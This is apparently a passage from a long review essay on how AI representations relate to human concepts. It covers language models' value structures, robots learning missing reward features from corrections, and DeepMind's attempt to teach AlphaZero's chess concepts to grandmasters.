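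*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that even small language models often chose the same word as most people in a similarity task, but that the similarities in the models' representations did not capture how much people disagreed.

Giving each person a separate matrix would require many ratings. Comparing every pair of 50 actions takes 1,225 similarity ratings, whereas rating how ethical each action is takes only 50, or 500 for all ten values. With 500 actions, the number of pairs rises to 124,750. Collecting similarity ratings is therefore worthwhile only if a model can learn from a sample of them and generalize to new actions, as AligNet does for images. A compromise would be one matrix for each group of people with similar concepts. People in such a group might have similar experiences. Oktar and colleagues note that networks trained on the same data are alike, and infer that people's concepts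 differ more because of their lives than because of their brains.

### How language models organise values

Developers are likely to take the similarities from a language model, and millions of users will then share that model's structure. Several recent studies compare this structure with people's.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put questions based on the World Values Survey to 106 models and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people. They scored both groups on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition and benevolence. The models formed tight clusters at the edge of the human range, and most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Most leading models were closest to the rarest of five human types, which makes up 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation,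 power and self-direction. There were exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only 15% further from the human average than the human baseline, compared with 186% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These are differences in judgement, and a model could give unusual answers about its own priorities while representing other people's values accurately. Schwartz's categories may also fit models better than they fit people. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared morals that people and GPT-4o wrote for stories. When GPT-4o classified the morals, 35.9% of the human ones expressed none of Schwartz's ten values, compared with 2.6% of its own. When Gemini classified them, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) builds a separate five-factor scheme for language models instead of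 borrowing a human one.

To study how values relate to each other, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models order the same 140 moral statements by priority, so that nobody could rate everything as important. The people fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. The researchers also compared the distances between statements for people with those for models. The highest rank correlation was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3. Newer models were not reliably closer to people, and GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1.

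The human and model distances are not quite comparable. The human distances come from differences between viewpoints, but the model distances come from differences between ten repeated runs of one model, which may be largely chance. Two Qwen models gave the same order every time and so received no score. Comparing each model's average order with the closest human viewpoint avoids the problem, but the highest correlation was still only 0.332. Part of the mismatch may come from the task. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average orders under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 or 0.30, depending on the settings, which makes its rankings poor evidence of any stable structure.

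*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), the study closest to Wynn and colleagues' question, tests whether models distinguish different kinds of "good". It uses sentences about good and bad deeds, with the number of grammatical errors varied independently of the morality of the deed. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but those of Qwen2.5 72B correlated at 0.39. On a scale from −10 to 10, a smaller Qwen model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

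The commercial chat models kept their judgements of grammar separate from morality, but not their judgements of price. Cho and colleagues added an object, such as a watch, to the background of each deed and asked the models for its economic value. GPT-5.4 nano's answers correlated at about 0.6 with the logarithm of the real price and at 0.46 with the morality of the deed. The study compared the answers with shop prices, so it doesn't show whether people would also undervalue a watch they associate with a crime.

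To see whether moral information caused the errors, Cho and colleagues found the direction in latent space that separates good deeds from bad ones and reversed each sentence's position along it. This raised the correlation between the smaller Qwen model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The models' moral ratings were little affected in return, since nearly all of them correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. A model's moral judgements can therefore closely match people's and still distort its estimates of other things. The researchers warn against suppressing the moral direction as a remedy, because this could damage the model's behaviour in other ways.

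## Robots that lack a feature people care about

A robot may lack a concept that matters to people, whereas a language model that confuses morality with price has both concepts. Suppose a household robot carries a cup of coffee across a table, and its owner wants it to keep away from a laptop. The robot compares paths by their *features*, which are measurable properties of its motion or surroundings. It has features for the length of the path and the height of the cup, but none for the cup's distance from the laptop.

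The robot multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get the cost of a path, and takes the cheapest. At first the weight is 1 for length and 0 for height, so it takes a short path, which happens to run high above the laptop. The owner grabs the arm and drags it down and around. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the usual rule for learning from such a correction:

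w′ = w − α (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)),

where w stands for the weights, Φ for the features of a path, and α for how much the robot learns from one correction. In the invented example below, the correction makes the path 1 decimetre longer and the cup 3 decimetres lower. With α = 0.2, the weight on length falls to 0.8 and the weight on height rises to 0.6.

| Path | Length (dm) | Height (dm) | Part above laptop (dm) | Cost before | Cost after |
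|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High, over the laptop (planned)** | 10 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 10.4 |
| **Low, around the laptop (corrected)** | 11 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 9.4 |
| **Low, over the laptop** | 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 8.6 |

The robot has learned from the correction to keep the cup low. It now ranks the owner's path above its original one, so the correction seems to have worked, but when the robot plans again, the path it ranks highest runs directly over the laptop, 10 centimetres above the keyboard.

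Something similar happened with a real robot arm whose only feature was the distance to the table. When people pushed the arm to hold a cup upright, it treated the pushes as information about the table and began to move erratically. Alice's observer went wrong because she overlooked part of the scene, whereas here the robot overlooks the cup's orientation.

### What the robot's representation should capture

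Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, state the problem in general form. A person turns observations o_H into a representation φ_H(o_H) of what matters for the task, and the robot turns its sensor readings o_R into φ_R(o_R). The alignment of the two is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R).

The matrix F translates the robot's representation into the person's, and the sum measures the error of the best translation over all situations. The last term adds a penalty of λ for each dimension of the robot's representation. In the coffee example, no combination of length and height gives the distance to the laptop for every laptop position, so some error always remains. Adding a laptop feature would remove that error and increase the penalty by λ. Adding a feature for the mug's colour would increase the penalty by the same amount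 without reducing the error.

The translation has to be linear because a robot can learn a linear one from few examples. A complicated enough translation could recover the distance to the laptop even from camera pixels, but someone would have to label many images for the robot to learn that translation.

Nobody can observe a person's φ_H directly, and Bobu and colleagues accept that the optimisation is intractable, so the formula is a standard for comparing methods rather than a procedure to carry out. It weighs errors by their numerical size, so a small error about something vital may count for less than a large one about something trivial.

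### What each kind of representation costs

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and compared the main kinds of representation by this standard.

| Representation | What people have to supply | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw observations** | Up to thousands of demonstrations per task | Contains everything the sensors record, but often fails in new settings |
| **Set of features** | A list of features, written by hand or taught one at a time | Learns from little data and generalises well, if the list is right |
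| **Embedding learned without human labels** | Practice tasks chosen by the designer, such as reconstructing an image | Compact and cheap, but may leave out what people care about |
| **Embedding learned with human labels** | Labels or comparisons aimed at the representation | More likely to contain what matters |
| **Graph of objects and relations** | Objects and relations, mostly specified by hand | Easy to inspect, but hard to make complete |

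Few studies have measured these differences. In one that Bobu and colleagues cite, features taught one at a time had a third as much alignment error as raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

Giving a robot all its raw sensor data doesn't ensure that it learns the right rule, because a handful of demonstrations fits many different rules. The robot could calculate the distance to the laptop from the positions of the arm and the laptop. But if the laptop was always on the left, "stay right" explains the demonstrations as well as "avoid the laptop" does.

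Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, tested a learner of this kind on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The learner received 97 numbers for each of the 21 steps of a path. When they moved the laptop after training, it scored 0.38, the same as a random baseline, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. More varied data would help, and robots can reuse data from other homes and tasks, but that data may not include what a particular owner cares about.

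### Noticing that a feature is missing

Before a robot can ask for a new feature, it has to detect that its current ones are insufficient. The 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues does this with a number β, which describes how closely a person's behaviour fits the robot's features. The probability of a demonstrated path x is

P(x | w, β) ∝ exp(−β w·Φ(x)).

With a high β, the person nearly always picks a path that scores well under the weights w. With β = 0, the person's choice of path is no better than random. Other methods fix β in advance and infer only w. Bobu and colleagues' method infers both, and if β is low for every choice of weights, the robot concludes that none of its features explains the demonstration.

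For a physical correction, the robot compares the person's push u with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed a known feature by the same amount. The estimate is

β = k / (2c (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and c is a constant for the cost of effort. The coffee drinker pushes mostly sideways, although a push straight down would have lowered the cup with less effort. If ‖u‖² is 25 and ‖u\*‖² is 5, the difference is 20. A nearly straight downward push might give a difference of 1, and so a confidence twenty times as high.

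Twelve people tried the method on a real robot arm. When they corrected something for which the robot had no feature, it ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a robot that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When it did have the feature, the two did equally well. The method kept the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still did not learn what its users wanted, and they did not rate it any better at completing the task.

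### Teaching the feature before the reward

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that has detected a missing feature asks the person for *feature traces* rather than more demonstrations of the whole task. To give a trace, the person places the robot's arm where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the feature no longer matters. Several traces in different directions and at different heights teach the robot the feature, but not how important it is.

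A small neural network then learns a function φ that gives every state s a value between 0 and 1. For two states s and s′, the method models the probability that the feature is stronger in s as

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Training makes earlier states in a trace score higher than later ones. It also pushes the start states of all traces towards one value and the end states towards another. This produces a lot of training data from little human effort. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the tests, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410, and pairing the start states with each other and the end states with each other adds another 90.

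The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the correction that its existing features could not explain to update only that weight. In the coffee example, the correction reduced the part of the path above the laptop from 3 to 0, so with α = 0.2 the laptop weight becomes 0.6 and the other weights stay at 1 and 0. The weighted total is now 11.8 for both paths over the laptop and 11 for the path around it, so the robot takes the path around, which has the lowest total.

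Bobu and colleagues taught a seven-jointed robot arm six features, including distance to the laptop when it was in a new place, and tested each feature at 10,000 positions, many far from the traces. Most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones, but the network learned only the general shape of the one that penalised passing between two objects.

They then compared the method with a deep network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In three tasks, each with one feature missing, feature traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more states (61 on average). In another study, 12 people new to the method gave ten traces per feature in a simulator. Their features were somewhat worse than an expert's but produced better rewards than an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. All 12 had a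 technical background, and the researchers had told them which features to teach.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to learning from demonstrations. The person first teaches the robot each feature separately, then how to combine them.

### Language models that propose features

Guiding a robot's arm by hand ten times is tedious when a person could say "mind the laptop" instead. Peng and colleagues (2024) built a system that gives a language model the robot's path and the person's, then prompts it to identify a feature that would explain the difference and write code to compute that feature. The system scored 0.93 in the test with the moved laptop, compared with 0.54 and 0.61 for two versions that relied on prompting alone. It scored only 0.53 in the test of keeping away from a person who had moved, no better than one of the prompting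 methods.

Language models can also remove features. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which of five features an instruction concerns, so that the learned reward ignores the others. This worked at least as well as simply giving the reward network the instruction, which left the network prone to picking up accidental correlations.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that combines several kinds of edit to a robot's list of features. If the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for the laptop, widens it to cover all electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In seven grid-world scenarios that required different edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Peng and colleagues' system, which can only add features, scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and a single prompt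 for a complete new list scored between 0.64 and 0.99. All three methods used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so a current model might benefit less from separate steps.

Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX significantly better than the add-only system at understanding their intent. But the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and most people share them, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense and fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. If an owner cared about the laptop but not about an old phone, the arm would still avoid both. FLEX also doesn't account for how much a feature matters, so "stay even further away" doesn't change the feature's weight.

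### Robots that ask

A robot may have a laptop feature and still learn nothing about it, because people who concentrate on keeping a cup upright tend to forget the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model a demonstration x by

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(x)),

where θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product of the two affects the demonstration. If it is near zero, the robot cannot tell indifference from inattention.

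Their system therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either attend to a feature or ignore it, then asks about the most likely gap. For example, it might report that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and request new demonstrations with that in mind.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after people watched the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. These effects are small, and the improvement depended on telling the learning algorithm which feature people had attended to. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer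 significant. The explanation was always correct, so the study did not test whether the robot could find the gap itself. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses detected gaps of this kind to choose which preference questions to ask. In Peng, Bobu and colleagues' *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a language model asks the person when it is uncertain about its estimate of their preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions*, like Merker and colleagues' system, starts from a list of candidate features. A robot using either system can ask about a laptop feature it has neglected, but not about a feature missing from the list.

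### Features that stay missing or come out wrong

Some features are hard to teach in any of these ways. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which a person may care about without knowing how to demonstrate it. A person and a robot can also define the same named feature differently. In the 2020 experiments on detection, 12 people showed the arm how to keep a cup close to the table. The robot measured closeness by adding up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path by that measure went straight down and then along the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, because that seemed natural. A single demonstration wasn't enough for the robot to infer with confidence what the person wanted, although all 12 together indicated the right feature.

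A robot may also learn a feature that only correlates with the intended one. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a harmless cup next to the laptop and gave feature traces that led the arm away from both. All four models they tested learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood, rather than the laptop itself.

To solve this, Ngui and colleagues keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the laptop instead. Nothing else changes, so the edit can only be about the laptop. Of four models trained on such edits, one learned roughly the right feature, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and the original network for feature traces could not connect the feature to the laptop at all. The researchers produced the edits themselves, so it is not yet known whether ordinary users would choose equally informative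 ones.

Failures are hardest to correct when the robot doesn't detect them. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate moving a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. For demonstrations from one starting position, the robot had appropriately low confidence in its inferences about what people cared about. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about avoiding the laptop. Pooling all the demonstrations reduced this confidence because other people had moved the cup straight past the laptop.

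The more features a robot has, the more likely it is that some combination of them explains any given correction. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit on detecting missing features. A long list of features from a language model therefore makes a missing feature less likely but harder to notice. Varied demonstrations help, though people in a household may not provide many.

Peng and colleagues' system avoided the problem in simulation by checking its paths against the true features, which a robot in a kitchen does not have. They suggest a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead. That person would have to see the robot when the wrong feature and the right one lead to different paths, such as after someone moves the laptop.

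## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Chess programs may have concepts that people lack. Programs have played better than the best humans for decades, and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached that level by playing only against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's latent space for concepts that people lack and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the final version of their 2023 preprint.

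Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to chess players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, accurately predicted the values of many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although the program had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for human-like play. A search for new concepts therefore has to filter out many that players already know.

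It also has to separate knowledge from computing power, since a program might find better moves just by examining more of them. Schut and colleagues exclude that kind of advantage. They define machine-only knowledge fairly generously, to include both ideas that people don't have and new combinations of ideas that people do have.

### Finding a direction that separates good lines from bad ones

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out sequences of moves and replies, called *lines*. For a given position, the researchers compared the line AlphaZero chose with one its search had rated lower. If every step of the chosen line shows more of some concept, such as piece activity, that concept may explain the choice.

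Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of the worse line. The method looks for a list of numbers v, one per unit of the network, that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it makes most entries zero, which fits the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. The inequality needs some margin, since an all-zero v would otherwise satisfy it.

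Suppose the margin is 1 and the network has only three units. The numbers are invented.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen line, step 1** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Worse line, step 1** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Chosen line, step 2** | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Worse line, step 2** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Unit A is higher by 2 in the chosen line at both steps. Unit B is higher at one step and lower at the other, and unit C is the same in both lines at step 1. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line a lead of exactly 1 at each step and gives units B and C zero weight.

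Some plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the chosen line had to contain less of the concept. They skipped pairs of lines that the search had rated about equal, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 units. With that many units and only a few steps, some direction will separate almost any two lines, whether or not that direction is meaningful. To narrow the possibilities, they added worse lines that follow the chosen line for at least one move before diverging. Each added line creates more inequalities that v must satisfy.

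They also chose starting positions that favoured advanced ideas. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which its network preferred a different move than an earlier version did. The earlier version was rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the later one should score about 61% against it. Both versions were therefore very good, and the differences between them were things the program had learned late.

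### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

Most of the resulting directions were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept from *prototypes*, which are positions where the chosen line scores higher along the direction v than a worse line at every step. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, then tested it on prototypes it had not seen.

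Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student matched the level on that concept that AlphaZero reached after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate directions. These included concepts that the student already knew and patterns that applied to a single position, so the figure does not measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

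The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k of the human directions and from k of the program's directions. The novelty score is

(error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions),

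with both errors squared. If the human directions leave an error of 0.4 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1% of what was left. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and about 17 passed both.

The researchers' most direct evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack comes from a related measurement. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then counted the independent directions each set spanned inside the network. In the layer with 16,384 units, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. In the layer that produces the moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions spanned nearly equal numbers of directions (728 and 730), so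 greater variety on the board does not obviously explain the difference inside the network.

However, this evidence is indirect because both sets of games went through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison measures what appears in human games as AlphaZero represents them. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The extra directions also may not be useful. The teachability test checks the usefulness of individual concepts, but not of the 5% as a whole.

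### A bishop that takes a detour

One puzzle from the study illustrates such a concept. White can bring out a bishop to e3 or, further along the same diagonal, to g5. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero played g5. Black then drives the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

Both sides have used an extra move, so White has lost no time. The position is exactly the one that the grandmaster's move would have produced, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. On h7, the pawn would have been right next to Black's king after castling, which moves the king to safety near the corner.

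The difference matters a few moves later. White's queen captures a pawn, and Black moves a knight so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. Players learn to count a queen as 9 points and a knight or bishop as 3, so White has given up 9 points for 6 and a pawn. This breaks the principle that you should not exchange a more valuable piece for less valuable ones. White still has the better position if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is so exposed, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on h7.

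In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn near White's king, which goes against the usual advice to keep the king safe. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals. They concede that this description may be incomplete and that the similarity between the two puzzles isn't obvious.

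They also drew a graph of how the concept relates to concepts that already have names. The graph linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which thousands of ordinary moves also do. The researchers suspect that a truly new concept might need a new word, and they avoided the problem by teaching with examples alone.

### The study of four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former holders of world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. No two grandmasters got the same concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles illustrated the same concept.

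In phase 1, the grandmasters looked for the best move in each puzzle. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
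| **3** | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| **All** | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The fourth grandmaster had the smallest gain, a single puzzle. The 2023 preprint gave this grandmaster's final score as 44%, or 7 out of 16. The published version gives 7 out of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits the old total. With 15 puzzles, the gain is 9 points.

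Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind the bishop's detour went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The 13 changes add up to a gain of 11 puzzles, with eight rises, three ties and two falls. The smallest standard error these whole-number changes could have is about 0.32, from five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three ties and two losses of one. A 95% confidence interval for the average gain would then run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The improvement would still be statistically significant, but only narrowly, whereas the reported standard error would make it very secure. A cruder test that only compares the number of rises with the number of falls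 gives p = 0.11.

### What the improvement could mean

Even if the scores really rose, something other than learning new concepts could have raised them. Phase 3 used different puzzles from phase 1. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, which prevents a systematic bias, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set can easily be harder than the other. Each grandmaster was also taught different concepts, so the study can't show whether a second player would have found the same puzzles easier after the lesson.

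No control group of grandmasters studied something else in phase 2, although the student networks had a control group that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison for people would give some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then test everyone on the same puzzles. This would be worth doing because the networks that trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, so they had learned not only the concept.

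Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero has drawbacks too. If a puzzle has two good moves, a grandmaster who finds the other one gets no credit in phase 1, and may learn by phase 3 which of them AlphaZero tends to prefer. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play the objectively best move, while people play to beat opponents who get tired and run short of time. A grandmaster might therefore understand a quiet manoeuvre and still choose an attack that is harder to defend against, which would reflect a difference in objectives rather than concepts. Marking the answers with an independent chess program, and accepting every move it rates about as highly as AlphaZero's, would partly address these problems.

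The most serious alternative explanation is that the grandmasters learned to look for strange moves in general, after a dozen examples in which the answer was a strange retreat or a sacrifice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed participants in this way, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they look for counterintuitive ideas all the time. That is plausible, but the same players missed 39 of the 52 puzzles in phase 1, so they evidently weren't looking for the counterintuitive ideas those puzzles required.

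A test could separate the two explanations by including positions that resemble the prototypes but in which the natural move is best. When a pawn on h6 wouldn't weaken Black's king, a player who understands why the bishop should go to g5 would put it on e3 instead, while a player who had only picked up the style would still go to g5. The two players would have scored equally well in this study, because the concept applied in every puzzle.

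The grandmasters' comments are stronger evidence that the moves surprised experts than that the experts could then apply the ideas elsewhere. One grandmaster explained that the quiet queen move stops a black knight, protects another square and prepares the pawn sacrifice, and added that playing for the sacrifice is "not natural". This shows that the grandmaster understood the plan, but AlphaZero had just revealed it. Others called ideas new or hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

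### Whether the grandmasters lacked a concept or missed a move

A chess blogger on the website Lichess doubts that the players were missing concepts. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the blogger argues that people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they overlook a critical move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, every grandmaster knows that a bishop on g5 can provoke a pawn to h6, but it is hard to see that White can safely lose the queen five moves into the line. On this view, phase 1 measured how far ahead the participants could calculate.

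The experiment with student networks is a partial answer. The students learned to find AlphaZero's moves in positions they hadn't seen, and they were judged by the move they ranked highest without any search. So something about the right move must be recognisable without trying out the variations one by one.

But a network can do some lookahead in its activations. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work on Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which found that its network encodes upcoming tactical moves as well as the present position. A person may have to work out move by move what a network recognises at once. The boundary between concept and calculation may therefore be different for people and networks, and the grandmaster study was not designed to find it.

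Other evidence suggests that strong chess networks depart from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the lower accuracy doesn't show that the deeper layers contain machine concepts. Those layers could also be dropping information they no longer need, or storing it in a form that the detector misses.

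The evidence makes it likely that AlphaZero has chess knowledge that the best players lack, if new combinations of old ideas count. The evidence that this knowledge consists of separate concepts, of the kind the method looks for, is much weaker. The study also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers tested only concepts that another network had picked up quickly from examples, and only on players with exceptional ability. Barthelemy (2025) found in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* that most players struggle to use even an ordinary chess program's recommendations, because the recommended lines are often too hard for them to follow.

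### Later attempts

Nobody outside DeepMind can repeat the original search exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are not public. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extended the method to Leela. Like the original, it contrasts better and worse lines of play, but it trains a separate network to break the activations down into many features at once, whereas the original solved for one direction at a time. This produces a catalogue of strategic features that other researchers can examine.

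In other recent work, Bhaskar and colleagues tried to put a program's reasons into words by connecting Leela's network to a small language model. They first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check. They then had the system analyse the positions after its three most promising moves and combine the results into an explanation of the current one. Training the system on its own improved explanations over seven rounds raised its playing strength from 1782 to 2697 Elo, close to the median grandmaster's rating of 2730 in fast games on Lichess. The researchers measured the quality of the explanations by the strength of the recommended moves, success at tactical puzzles, and language models' ratings of how coherent the text was. None of these measures shows whether a person would learn from reading the explanations.

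*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) introduces a test for explanations similar to the one the grandmaster study lacked. A language model explains why one move is better than another by naming a *motif*, written as a short program that returns yes or no for any position. A good motif is present after the better move and absent both after the weaker move and in "nearby negatives", which are positions reached when play continues from the better move until a later mistake loses the advantage. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups of positions.

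Current language models did badly when simply asked for motifs. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. One of its motifs checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of the examples but also of every nearby negative. Press and Golubev then had each model propose motifs over 100 rounds and tested them on 200,000 positions, half winning and half losing. They kept the motifs that were more common in winning positions and did not largely duplicate another. Their method explains a move by selecting the most relevant of these motifs. With this method, Fable 5's average rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested.

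These motifs are easier to state than AlphaZero's concepts, but they are also closer to what players already know. Having more valuable pieces than the opponent appears in most of the collections, as does having both bishops when the opponent doesn't. A few motifs are odd, including a rule from GLM-5.2 that counts pieces only on the 16 squares between c3 and f6. Press and Golubev don't claim that the motifs reproduce the chess program's internal reasoning, so a motif may reliably identify good positions without revealing anything new to human players.

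They also asked 15 titled players to choose between explanations from their method and from direct prompting. The players preferred the new method in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes an even split. The players judged the explanations but did not have to use them. A 2026 study by Cui and colleagues, which Press and Golubev describe, came closer to testing teaching. It turned a chess program's lines into written plans and checked whether people could follow them when the opponent replied differently. Comparisons with people who had no machine to learn from have to come from experiments outside chess, such as *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025).

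## Whether people take up strategies and proofs found by machines

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for judging machine learning, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a list of rules. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches this to a person, who then does better than someone who studied only the data.

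*Learning to Play* (2026) places most of modern machine learning, including AlphaGo, at Michie's weak level. Yet people have learned from systems that never stated any rules, so the third level (teaching people) depends less strictly on the second (stating rules) than Michie's scheme suggests.

### The first test of the third criterion

Muggleton and colleagues gave 43 cognitive science students an invented chemistry problem. The students had to work out from a few examples which pairs of substances counted as exothermic. The hidden rule had the same form as "grandparent". The first substance had to be linked to a third substance, which had to be linked to the second, and each link could be either of two kinds. A program called Metagol found the rule from the examples.

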